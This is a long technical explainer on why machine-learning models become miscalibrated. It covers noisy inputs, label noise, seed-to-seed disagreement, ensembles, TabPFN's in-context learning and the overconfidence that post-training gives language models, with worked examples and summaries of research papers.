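Classes that were distinct in training can overlap when the inputs get worse. Take the two bell curves at δ = 3 and a model that has learned the correct probabilities, 1/(1 + exp(−3x)). Suppose a faulty sensor then doubles the standard deviation of both curves. The best possible accuracy falls from 93% to 77%, and the correct probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−3x/4)), so the model's scores are four times too large. Its average confidence still stays at 93%, because the noise pushes many inputs further from the midpoint, where the model is almost certain. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 would restore calibration, but fitting the temperature on clean data would give 1.

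Real models don't always behave this badly. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper, OpenAI's pretrained speech recogniser. They added wordless, speech-like noise to 400 recorded sentences at 29 signal-to-noise ratios. At 0 decibels, the speech and noise have equal power, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They counted a token (a word or part of one) as a confident error if it was wrong and Whisper gave it a probability of at least 70%.

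| Speech relative to noise | ECE | Confident errors, share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 decibels | 4.1 points | 5.0% |
| 0 to 5 | 3.6 | 5.0% |
| −5 to 0 | 3.8 | 5.1% |
| −10 to −5 | 5.7 | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 | 11.2 | 12.7% |
| −18 to −15 | 24.0 | 22.4% |

Whisper's word errors began to climb steeply below 0 decibels, but it stayed calibrated until somewhere between −5 and −10 because its confidence fell along with its accuracy. In heavier noise it became clearly overconfident. One possible reason is that Whisper writes its transcript token by token, so the words already written can make the next one look likely even if the audio is unintelligible. Huo and colleagues left out transcripts that were obviously invented, so the table may understate the overconfidence.

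Choosing one temperature for each noise level hardly reduced Whisper's overconfidence. It lowered ECE from 8.6 to 8.2 points across the noisier conditions (−18 to −5 decibels), so knowing how bad the recording is isn't enough to identify which words are wrong. A small network that picked out suspicious tokens and lowered confidence only on those brought ECE down to 3.6 points. But the network couldn't raise confidence, and between −5 and 0 decibels, where Whisper had been well calibrated, it doubled ECE to 7.6 points.

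### Features that stay the same when the information is gone

The satellite models under artificial cloud were overconfident much sooner. Lehmann and colleagues also tested them with sensor noise and motion blur, and they were overconfident in every case. At the middle severity, average accuracy was 15% under sensor noise and 66% under blur, compared with 84% on clean images. At the same severity, ECE under sensor noise averaged 69 points for models pretrained on satellite data and 43 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under blur, the averages were 17 and 7.

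The linear classifier on top of these fixed models computes a weighted sum of the features, which doesn't measure whether they still carry information about the class. Thick cloud can therefore hide the difference between a field and a forest and still leave the classifier confident. Suppose that cloud replaces the useful measurement in the δ = 3 example with the value 2 for every image. The score is then always 6, and the model reports class 1 with 99.8% confidence although it is right only half the time.

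Lehmann and colleagues measured how well the arrangement of the images in feature space was preserved after the damage, on a scale where 1 means no change. The satellite-pretrained models averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61. Models with higher scores tended to be more overconfident. Of the satellite-pretrained models' test predictions, 14% were wrong, made with more than 90% confidence, and based on features that had moved more than the median, compared with 6% for the other models. Panopticon, a satellite-pretrained model, also scored high but made fewer of these errors than any other model they measured.

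This failure can occur without pretraining. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, a baseline with random, untrained image filters reached an ECE of 65 points under moderate cloud, higher than any pretrained model. Pretraining may still affect how severe the failure is. A lack of cloudy images in the satellite data can't fully explain the difference between models pretrained on satellite images and those pretrained on everyday photographs, because the difference also appeared under noise and blur. Lehmann and colleagues consider it harder to rule out that the models trained on photographs saw more blurring and colour changes in training. The groups also differed in architecture and size.

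### Hard cases look like wrong labels

Overlapping classes also make it harder to find labelling errors. Many methods for noisy data use the *small-loss criterion*, which treats training examples with a low loss as correctly labelled and discards or downweights the rest. This works if wrong labels produce a higher loss than correct ones. But if a model gives two classes 50% each on some image, the loss is 0.69 with either label, so the loss cannot show whether the label is right.

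In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) measured how much the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap, using 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight possible diagnoses. They changed some of the labels and trained a small network on frozen features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. The two loss distributions overlapped by 53% with 20% random errors, and by 61% with 40% errors, whether those errors were random or swapped the label for a similar diagnosis.

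They give two reasons. A small network on fixed features has little freedom, which keeps all the losses in a narrow range. Similar diagnoses also have similar features, so swapping their labels changes the loss less. They contrast their figures with an overlap of 20% to 30% from earlier work, for developers who train small added modules inside the pretrained model. They did not measure that overlap on the same images.

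With an overlap of 61%, the best decision based on loss alone would still be right about 70% of the time if correct and wrong labels were equally common, much as for two bell curves at δ = 1. In Li and Wang's experiments, the loss was still informative. With 40% random errors, 95% of the labels were correct among the 39% of examples with the lowest loss, compared with 82% when they used the alternative they favour, selecting examples whose label matched the model's prediction. With errors between similar diagnoses, 82% were correct when selecting by loss and 79% when selecting by agreement with the model. When they kept about 60% of the examples in that harder case, only 68% of the selected labels were correct, hardly better than the 60% in the full dataset.

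Filtering can particularly harm rare classes. In *co-teaching*, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other to train on. When 40% of labels were changed to similar diagnoses, co-teaching classified 68% of the test images correctly, but none of the images of three of the rare diagnoses.

Even a filter that improves accuracy could make a model overconfident. On the correctly labelled 70% inputs above, a model that has learned this probability has a loss of 0.36 on the examples labelled 1 and 1.20 on those labelled 0. Keeping only the low-loss examples, or only those whose labels match the model's prediction, removes the examples labelled 0. A model trained on the remaining examples, all labelled 1, will learn to predict 1 with certainty. Li and Wang reported accuracy but not calibration, so their experiments don't show how large this effect is in practice.

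## Why do equally accurate models give different answers with high confidence?

A model's output for a given input depends partly on the training data and partly on chance, such as the random starting weights or the order of the examples. Two models trained by the same procedure can therefore be equally accurate and still give opposite answers for the same input. Both can be highly confident, because each model's confidence depends on the size of its own scores and not on what other models would output.

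People use "high variance" to mean either that a single model's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 on most inputs, as is common in language models after instruction tuning, or that the probability for one fixed input changes from run to run. The first can occur without the second when the classes are well separated and there is plenty of data, because every run can be nearly certain and agree with the others.

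### Noise, bias and variance

Let p be the probability that one run gives to class 1 for some input, and let p̄ be the average over many runs. The gap between a fresh label y and the prediction has three parts:

y − p = (y − η) + (η − p̄) + (p̄ − p)

If we square this and average over labels and runs, the cross terms vanish, because a fresh label doesn't depend on which run we picked:

expected Brier score = η(1 − η) + (p̄ − η)² + Var(p)

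The first term is irreducible noise, which remains even if the model outputs η exactly. The second is squared bias, the error of the average run, and the third is variance between runs. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, name the same three sources of error.

Suppose a learner estimates η as the share of class 1 among n similar training examples. Its bias is zero and its variance is η(1 − η)/n, which grows as examples become scarcer and as η approaches 50%. With five examples each, two such learners trained on separate samples give different answers 0.2% of the time at η = 95%, 27% of the time at 70% and 48% of the time at 55%. With one example, the learner is the memorising model described earlier, which gives 100% confidence every time even though its variance is as large as the noise.

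This formula doesn't apply directly to runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), because they all see the same examples. But a large model can fit a small dataset in many ways. *GRAIN* (Bui, Yao and Wang, 2026) argues that the surplus of parameters amplifies the randomness rather than creating it, so that small differences early in training lead to very different models. A weak signal adds to the effect because it keeps probabilities near 50%, where the S-shaped curve is steepest. Raising a score by 1 moves a probability of 50% to 73%, but moves one of 95% only to 98%.

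### Ten confident runs

Suppose that six of ten runs give 95% to answer A and the other four give 95% to answer B. Those four give A only 5%, so the average for A is 59%. The variance across runs is 0.194. If the true chance of A is also 59%, the bias is zero and the noise is 0.242, so a single run's expected Brier score is 0.436. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. A run picked at random is right 52% of the time.

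A model that fits all its training labels assigns high confidence to the answers from whichever solution its training run found. Someone who trains only one model therefore sees 95% confidence in one answer and no sign that another equally accurate model would give a different one.

Calibration limits how often two runs can confidently disagree. If two calibrated runs both report 95% confidence on the same 1,000 inputs, each is wrong on about 50 of them. At least one run must be wrong wherever they disagree, so they can disagree on at most about 100 inputs. If they disagree on many more, at least one of them is overconfident, and we can show this without labels.

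### Language models fine-tuned on tables

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues measured these conflicts in pretrained language models in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2025). They turned each row of a table into sentences of the form "The [column name] is [value]" and fine-tuned (further trained) the model T0 on 64, 128 or 512 labelled rows. In each setting, they made 40 models that differed only in the random seed. They counted models as equally good if their error was at most two percentage points above a reference model's.

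| Dataset | Average accuracy, 64 examples | 512 examples | Inputs with conflicting answers, 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83% | 85% | 10% | 11% |
| Bank | 66% | 81% | 11% | 14% |
| Car | 81% | 94% | 19% | 8% |
| Diabetes | 71% | 78% | 29% | 16% |
| German credit | 71% | 72% | 18% | 23% |
| Heart | 78% | 82% | 6% | 18% |

An input counts as conflicting if even one of the 40 models gives a different answer from the rest. Any two models disagreed much less often, on 2% to 11% of inputs on average. Even if the 40 models split evenly on an input, only about half the pairs disagree, so the average disagreement between pairs can be at most about half the share of conflicting inputs. In five of the 18 settings, including all three for Adult, the reported average is above this limit, so the two figures cannot both be right. Conflicts are clearly common, but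 their exact rates are uncertain.

More training examples reduced the share of conflicting inputs on only two of the six datasets. This may be because models trained on 64 examples stay close to the pretrained model they all started from. Those models would then agree because they share its errors, which adds bias instead of variance.

A model's stated confidence predicted disagreement between models much better on some datasets than on others. With 128 examples, the rank correlation between one model's confidence and the rate of disagreement between pairs of models was 0.93 on Diabetes, 0.46 on Heart and 0.26 on Car. The correlation between confidence and the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the 40 models gave an input ranged from 0.95 on Diabetes to 0.01 on Car. Hamman and colleagues explained this with a test on artificial two-dimensional data. The fine-tuned models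 had stray patches of one class inside regions where they should have been confident of the other, and the patches moved when the seed changed.

A proposed check called "local stability" needs only one model. It samples 30 points close to the input in the model's internal representation, takes the average confidence there and subtracts the average change in confidence. Local stability usually predicted conflicts better than confidence did, and its correlation with disagreement between pairs of models was 0.90 on the Heart dataset and 0.91 on Car. On a large set of hospital readmissions, 20% of one model's predictions had a confidence of at least 75% but a stability below 75%. Nobody retrained the model on this dataset, so it is unknown how many of those predictions would change with another seed.

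### Arbitrary predictions about people

Cooper and colleagues studied older kinds of model on data about people, and varied the training data instead of the seed. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which records whether defendants in the United States reoffended. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on each of 101 resampled versions of the training set, then calculated, for each person, the chance that two of the forests agree. They call this *self-consistency*, which is 1 when all the forests agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly.

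About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the forests split more evenly than about 82 to 18 on their predictions. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which forest a court used. On the Adult income data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

The forests were also less accurate on the unstable cases. Cooper and colleagues combined the forests' predictions on the Adult data by vote and made no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. The error was 8% on the cases with a prediction and close to 40% on the rest, compared with 17% for a single forest. On COMPAS, the same rule would exclude almost half of all cases.

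*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes equally accurate but conflicting models as prevalent in noisy prediction tasks, of which recidivism prediction is a typical example. Individual bad labels can contribute to these conflicts. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) point to training examples whose labels no good model can predict, which can make predictions for nearby inputs vary widely.

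How much models conflict also depends on which ones we count as equally good. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compare two datasets that differ in a single example, and accept any model whose error is below the same fixed limit. They prove, under some assumptions, that the dataset with more overlap between the classes has fewer acceptable models, and so no more conflict. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because studies that compare different tasks usually set the limit relative to what is achievable on each task. Many mediocre models then count as acceptable on a noisy task, whereas under a fixed limit the noise would push their error too high.

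Conflicting predictions can be found without thousands of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set gives a good estimate of these conflicts if the models differ in both their training data and their parameters.

### Can disagreement replace test labels?

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two training runs of an image network often disagree at about the same rate as either is wrong. With 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, networks trained on separate data had a test error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the test images. When the networks shared their training data and differed only in their starting weights, the error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%. If the two rates matched everywhere, we could estimate accuracy without labels.

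Two independent runs disagree as often as a single run is wrong if the runs' votes are calibrated. Suppose 60% of runs choose A and 40% choose B on a group of inputs. Two runs differ on such an input with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Calibration means that A is the correct label for 60% of these inputs. A run is wrong when it chooses B and the label is A (0.4 × 0.6) or when it chooses A and the label is B (0.6 × 0.4), so its error rate is also 48%. The same argument works for every other split.

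Without calibration, the equality can fail badly. If many runs memorise the same training labels for the 70% inputs from before, they never disagree about those inputs but are still wrong 42% of the time. Changing the seed doesn't reveal these errors because every run learned them from the same labels.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular, because checking whether the votes are calibrated requires the labels that the method was meant to replace. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on images where the networks disagreed more, and worse still on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity but consider calibration a reasonable assumption when the test data resemble the training data.

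### Fine-tuned models share many of their errors

Fine-tuned language models often disagree with each other much less often than they are wrong. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, every run was about 85% accurate, but two runs disagreed on only 5% of the questions. When two runs agreed, they were right 87% of the time, only slightly more often than a single run. In Hamman and colleagues' results, pairs of models also disagreed less often than the average model was wrong in all 18 settings.

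Starting from the same pretrained model may partly explain why all the runs share some errors, but it can't fully explain it, because Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement rates were close to error rates for many pretrained image networks. Wrong or ambiguous test labels would also cause all the runs to make the same errors.

In other cases the seeds produce models of very different quality. Zhou and colleagues found that runs agreed only 72% of the time on one version of RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, but the runs' accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with ten seeds each. On PubMedQA, a small set of medical research questions, Mistral-7B averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 19 points, while Qwen-7B averaged 73% with a standard deviation of half a point. Mistral-7B varied so much on PubMedQA because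 some runs failed outright. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its standard deviation was only 0.7 points. A developer can catch failed runs by measuring accuracy, but conflicts between equally accurate models are harder to notice.

Larger models still have this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more across three seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe, and the developers had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. The language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

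### What averaging repairs

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several models. With K independent runs, averaging divides the variance term by K and leaves the noise and the squared bias unchanged. The ten runs above, each 95% confident, become a single prediction of 59% for A. If the true chance is 59%, the Brier score falls from 0.436 to 0.242, the lowest possible. But all ten runs may share an error, perhaps because they learned from the same mislabelled records. If the true chance is 20%, the average is still 59% and its Brier score is 0.31, worse than always answering 50%.

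Averaging models' predictions also tends to lower confidence, whether or not it was too high. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show this for two classes by subtracting the average of p(1 − p) from the Brier score. The difference is zero for a calibrated model, and they treat a positive value as overconfidence and a negative value as underconfidence. Averaging equally weighted models lowers this difference by exactly twice the variance between their predictions. If every member is calibrated and any two differ, the ensemble is therefore underconfident by this measure.

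Averaging two doctors' opinions can understate the probability of a diagnosis when their evidence is independent. If both doctors are calibrated and 80% sure of the same diagnosis, and the disease and its alternative were equally likely beforehand, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the correct probability is 94%. The average is still 80%. Runs that share their training data provide much less independent evidence than the doctors do, so averaging their predictions usually understates the probability by less.

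Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging predictions can worsen calibration in networks trained with Mixup, which are often already underconfident. In one test on CIFAR-100, they used dropout to make many models from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. The individual models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 points, while their ensemble had an ECE of 9.1. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that ensembles forecasting the El Niño climate cycle had a higher ECE than almost all their members because averaging both raised accuracy and lowered confidence.

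*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites a result by Wu and Gales that an ensemble can be underconfident even when each member is calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the average, which roughly halved the ECE of ordinary ensembles on several small image datasets. In the El Niño study, temperature scaling also brought the ensembles' ECE back into the range of their members'.

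## What changes when a pretrained model is adapted to a small noisy dataset?

How much wrong labels can distort a pretrained model depends largely on how the developer adapts it. The developer can train a small classifier on the model's fixed features, update the model's own weights, or leave the weights unchanged and supply labelled examples in the input. Updating the weights gives the model the most room to memorise wrong labels, and supplying examples gives it the least. TabPFN, a model for tabular data that adapts only through examples in its input, is well calibrated on most clean data. Researchers have tested it with up to 40% of the labels flipped, but they measured accuracy or ranking, not calibration.

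### What each method can memorise

A common version of the image model DINOv2 represents each image with 768 numbers, so a two-class linear classifier trained on them has 768 weights. Such a classifier can usually fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, for up to about two examples per weight, or roughly 1,500 examples here. It could therefore usually fit every wrong label among 1,000 scans and assign those labels nearly 100% probability, but not among 10,000. Compressing the features to 64 numbers lowers the limit to about 130 examples.

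Updating the weights practically removes this limit, because the model can also change its features until a mislabelled scan resembles the class it was wrongly given. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even 65,000 is far more than the number of labels in a small dataset. The random seed partly determines which of the many possible fits the model reaches.

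When the examples are in the prompt, the model isn't trained on them, so training can't push its confidence in their labels towards 100%. A wrong label affects only the answers the model gives while that label is in the prompt. But the model can still copy the label of a similar example, and the choice and order of the examples can bias its probabilities.

### The findings of 2019 and 2023

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, showed that when labels are wrong, a network trained from scratch does not become as accurate as a pretrained one by training for longer, because it also memorises more errors. Some researchers had argued in 2018 that it does become as accurate, so pretraining mainly saves time. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on shrunken ImageNet photographs and then updated all its weights on CIFAR images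 for 10 epochs, compared with 100 epochs for a network trained from scratch. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the training labels with random ones and averaged the test error over that range.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining cut the average test error across levels of label noise from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-10 remained when they left 153 related classes out of the pretraining data. Adding a correction that used trusted labels for 5% of the CIFAR-10 images reduced the error further, to 7.2%. Pretraining also improved calibration, even where it made little difference to accuracy.

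Much of the protection against wrong labels probably came from the short training. But short training on wrong labels also tends to leave a model underconfident, like the encoder that Khan and Misri fine-tuned for four epochs.

In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used small samples of seven datasets to compare four ways of applying Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions: giving it the question alone, adding examples to the prompt, fine-tuning it, and combining fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. They reported miscalibration with all four methods on every task except recognising what a customer wants.

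Some of the reported calibration errors can't be right. On a two-class sentiment task with examples in the prompt, the reported accuracy is 95%, the log loss is 0.135 and the expected calibration error is 91.5 points. That log loss means the model gave the correct answer an average probability of at least 87%, so its confidence can't have differed from its accuracy by 91.5 points.

On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, combining fine-tuning with examples, instead of using examples alone, raised the score from 38% to 47%. It also raised log loss from 1.23 to 2.34, which is worse than the 1.61 that uniform guessing would give. The fine-tuned model was therefore badly overconfident despite its higher score, on data where neighbouring grades overlap. On the customer task, the same change lowered log loss from 0.21 to 0.08.

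### Fine-tuning can also make a model underconfident

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, adapted an image, a text and an audio model to ten-class tasks, with between 5 and 1,000 correctly labelled examples per class. With five examples per class, the text model was 30% accurate after full fine-tuning, 40% after LoRA and 44% with a linear classifier on fixed features. Updating the weights began to help with fewer examples for the audio model, whose pretraining data had little in common with the spoken digits in the test. With 20 examples per digit, LoRA reached 93% accuracy, full fine-tuning 90% and the linear classifier 54%.

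Fine-tuned models had an average ECE of 13 to 23 points, depending on the number of examples. The most extreme case was an underconfident audio model. After full fine-tuning on 50 examples per digit, it was right 98% of the time but never more than 25% confident. Training had stopped when validation accuracy levelled off, while the model's scores were still small, because the stopping rule was based on accuracy and not log loss. Fitting a single temperature on held-out labels cut the model's ECE from 79.5 points to 1.6.

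These results narrow the 2023 conclusion. Fine-tuning on scarce data often gives poorly calibrated probabilities, but whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the stopping rule and the learning rate as well as the data.

### Why TabPFN behaves differently

TabPFN takes as input a whole labelled table, for example with one row per patient, and a new unlabelled row. It outputs the probability of each class for the new row. Adapting it to a hospital's data means using the hospital's labelled table as the input table, and the model's weights do not change.

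*TabPFN* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how TabPFN's developers trained the model on about 130 million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random causal model, a network of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others plus random noise. They then hid the labels of some rows and trained TabPFN to predict them from the remaining rows, using log loss.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model lowers its loss by becoming more confident in the training labels, including the wrong ones. Memorising the visible labels doesn't help in the same way in TabPFN's training, because the loss depends only on labels missing from the input. If the visible labels are noisy, the hidden ones are too, so a network that treated every visible label as correct would have a higher loss. Because the tables keep changing, training also comes close to the ideal case of unlimited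 fresh data, in which log loss is lowest only at the true probability.

The true probability here takes account of everything the visible rows leave open. Several explanations usually fit a small table, and the best prediction is a weighted average over them:

p(label | x, table) = Σ p(label | x, explanation) · p(explanation | table)

The sum covers all possible explanations, each weighted by how plausible it is given the table. Statisticians call the result the *posterior predictive distribution*. Suppose the chance of class 1 for some input could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely beforehand. After a single label of 1, the weighted average is 67%. A network that memorises this label predicts close to 100%, because it uses only the explanation that fits best.

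TabPFN approximates the sum in one pass instead of calculating it. Its training pushes it towards the average because no other output has a lower expected log loss on the artificial tables, so its calibration depends on those tables. If nearly all of them had noiseless labels, a prediction well above 67% would be right after one label, but the same prediction would be overconfident on a noisy table.

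### Where the calibration holds and where it fails

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used TabPFN as the final classifier on features from 11 pretrained image, text and audio models. When the labels were correct, it ranked best on average among nine classifiers for expected calibration error (ECE). In ten-class tests with 100 examples per class, its ECE was 3.1 points, compared with 6.9 for logistic regression. TabICL and TabDPT, which also predict from labelled rows in their input, did at least as well. Temperature scaling lowered the other classifiers' ECE to about TabPFN's level, but their log loss stayed higher.

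Fine-tuning can destroy this advantage. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *TabTune*, compared several tabular models before and after updating all their weights, on two collections of datasets without added noise:

| Model | Collection | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | TALENT | 2.8 points | 2.9 | 85% | 85% |
| TabPFN | TabZilla | 4.3 | 4.7 | 88% | 84% |
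| OrionMSP | TALENT | 2.2 | 4.7 | 85% | 79% |
| OrionMSP | TabZilla | 3.1 | 7.7 | 88% | 75% |
| TabICL | TALENT | 2.2 | 7.7 | 85% | 77% |
| TabICL | TabZilla | 3.7 | 15.3 | 87% | 57% |

Tanna and colleagues suggest that TabPFN's probabilistic design makes it more resilient. That can't be the whole reason, since TabICL also learned to predict labels from examples by training on synthetic tables. The fine-tuning settings may have suited TabPFN better.

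Real tables can also differ from the artificial ones TabPFN was trained on. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that TabPFN's calibration is only guaranteed for data that the artificial tables represent adequately. For other data, adding more rows may not help. Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave TabPFN a regression task in which 100 variables all mattered equally. TabPFN did much worse than ordinary least squares, and adding rows did not improve its performance. They suspect that such tasks were rare in its training, but the developers have not released the artificial tables.

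Classes of unequal size cause a more common problem. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found that TabPFN was well calibrated when the two classes were equally common, but became increasingly biased towards the larger class as they became unequal. It proposes moving the threshold for choosing the rare class, which improves the decisions but leaves the predicted probability of that class, such as a rare disease, too low.

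### Tests with flipped labels

TabPFN learned to predict hidden labels that came from the same source as the visible ones. If random errors have flipped 35% of the labels in a table of patients, an ideal version of TabPFN would therefore predict the recorded labels, errors included, and its confidence in the correct labels would be up to 35 percentage points too low. It could still rank the patients perfectly, because random flips don't change their order.

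In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) gave TabPFN 6,000 artificial rows with two useful features and 14 random ones, and flipped up to 35% of the labels. TabPFN's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of class 1 above a random member of class 0, did not fall, and the network kept most of its attention on the useful features. They did not measure calibration, and they call their explanations for the robustness speculative.

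Zhang, Tan and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured how much TabPFN's error on correct labels exceeded that of the best possible classifier. One of their two tasks used normal distributions with δ = 3 and 90% of the rows in one class. With 30% of labels flipped and at least 5,000 rows, TabPFN nearly matched the best possible classifier on both tasks. At 40%, it did noticeably worse when the training set was small. This is strong evidence that TabPFN makes good decisions under heavy random noise, but error doesn't measure whether its probabilities were right.

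Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that random errors in 10% or 20% of the training labels made TabPFN more likely to beat the most accurate alternative classifier. They measured calibration only with clean training labels. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a similar test on six real datasets, with up to half of the training labels replaced by random ones. TabICLv2's ranking quality tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods.

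All these errors were random. If labellers consistently mislabel one kind of patient, the wrong labels form a pattern that averaging over explanations gives no reason to reject.

### A contrary result on weakly separated tables

*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tabular foundation models are overconfident on noisy, weakly separated data. On 20 artificial datasets of this kind, the pretrained models ranked cases better than boosted decision trees (ROC-AUC of 0.924 compared with 0.889) but scored much lower on a measure of reliability (0.614 compared with 0.840).

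The measure comes from *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. It uses held-out labels to choose a cutoff so that about 90% of the sets contain the right answer. De Melo Costa and colleagues group the sets by size and report how often sets in the worst group contain the right answer. If single-answer sets are right only 60% of the time, a user who treats them as near-certain will be misled.

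Even a perfect model can get a low score on this measure. For two bell curves at δ = 1, a model that outputs η exactly gives a single answer for 49% of the inputs and both answers for the rest. The right answer is in 90% of all sets but in only 80% of the single-answer sets. At δ = 0.5, the 80% falls to 68%. At δ = 3, the perfect model is right more than 90% of the time, so the method has to produce some empty sets to get down to 90%, and the score is zero if those sets count as a group.

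The low scores are therefore a reason for caution in using the prediction sets, but they don't establish that the models' probabilities were too high. The comparison with trees on the same data is more informative than the absolute score, though greater accuracy can itself lower the score by producing empty sets. A signed calibration gap on the 20 datasets would show more directly whether the probabilities were too high.

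### Averaging over fine-tuned weights

*Bayesian fine-tuning* tries to average a large model's predictions the way an ensemble does. Ordinary LoRA learns one correction to the weights, whereas a Bayesian version learns a distribution over corrections, draws several from it and averages the resulting probabilities.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, tested one such method on language models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. It reduced ECE by up to 84% and log loss by up to 76% compared with competing methods, kept accuracy competitive and needed about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. Typical gains are smaller than these maximums. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, instead randomly switch off parts of the LoRA correction, which limits what the model can fit during training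 and provides different versions to average afterwards. They also report better calibration without a loss of accuracy.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian adaptation methods, concludes that developers who mainly want a calibrated classifier will probably find it easier to collect validation data and fit a temperature. The Bayesian methods helped most when the base model contained little information about the subject and there were few training examples. Their predictions were also less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and the better methods often outperformed ensembles of separately trained models while taking less time to train.

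For a small noisy dataset, the choice between temperature scaling and Bayesian fine-tuning depends partly on where trustworthy labels are available. Temperature scaling requires holding some of them out of training to fit the temperature, while Bayesian fine-tuning can train on all of them.

### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

Errors in the pretraining labels can impair the features a model learns, even if the dataset for the new task is clean. In their 2024 paper *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Hao Chen and colleagues added label errors to the data used to pretrain image models, then adapted the models to other tasks. A small amount of noise sometimes improved performance when the new task's training and test data were alike, but noise always worsened performance when they differed substantially. A developer who tests only on data similar to the training data could therefore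 see a slight improvement and miss the harm.

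## Why does post-training make language models too sure?

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a *base model*. Developers then turn it into an assistant by *post-training*. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Miscalibration raises a base model's training loss, but a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize it. Such a reward pushes confidence towards 100%, even on questions nobody could answer with certainty. The overconfidence tends to be worst on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy doesn't rise with confidence.

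In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but that the match was much poorer after post-training.

### Why text prediction favours calibration

Base models are trained to minimise log loss on the next piece of text. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on some group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would cut the average log loss on those questions by about 0.02. If a small change to the network could do this, training should already have made that change.

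Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument to answers of any length. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a longer sentence, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of confidence. They sample 50 answers, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this share matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

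They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment like the one from 70% to 60% can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy to learn.

The model generates its answer one token at a time, and this affects which adjustments are easy. Making "Paris" answers less likely means changing the probabilities from the first token onwards. Changing them by the right amount requires an estimate of how likely the model is to end up with a "Paris" answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra circuit can make the adjustment if such estimates are available throughout the answer. The assumption about pretraining has only partial theoretical support, so the full explanation remains a conjecture.

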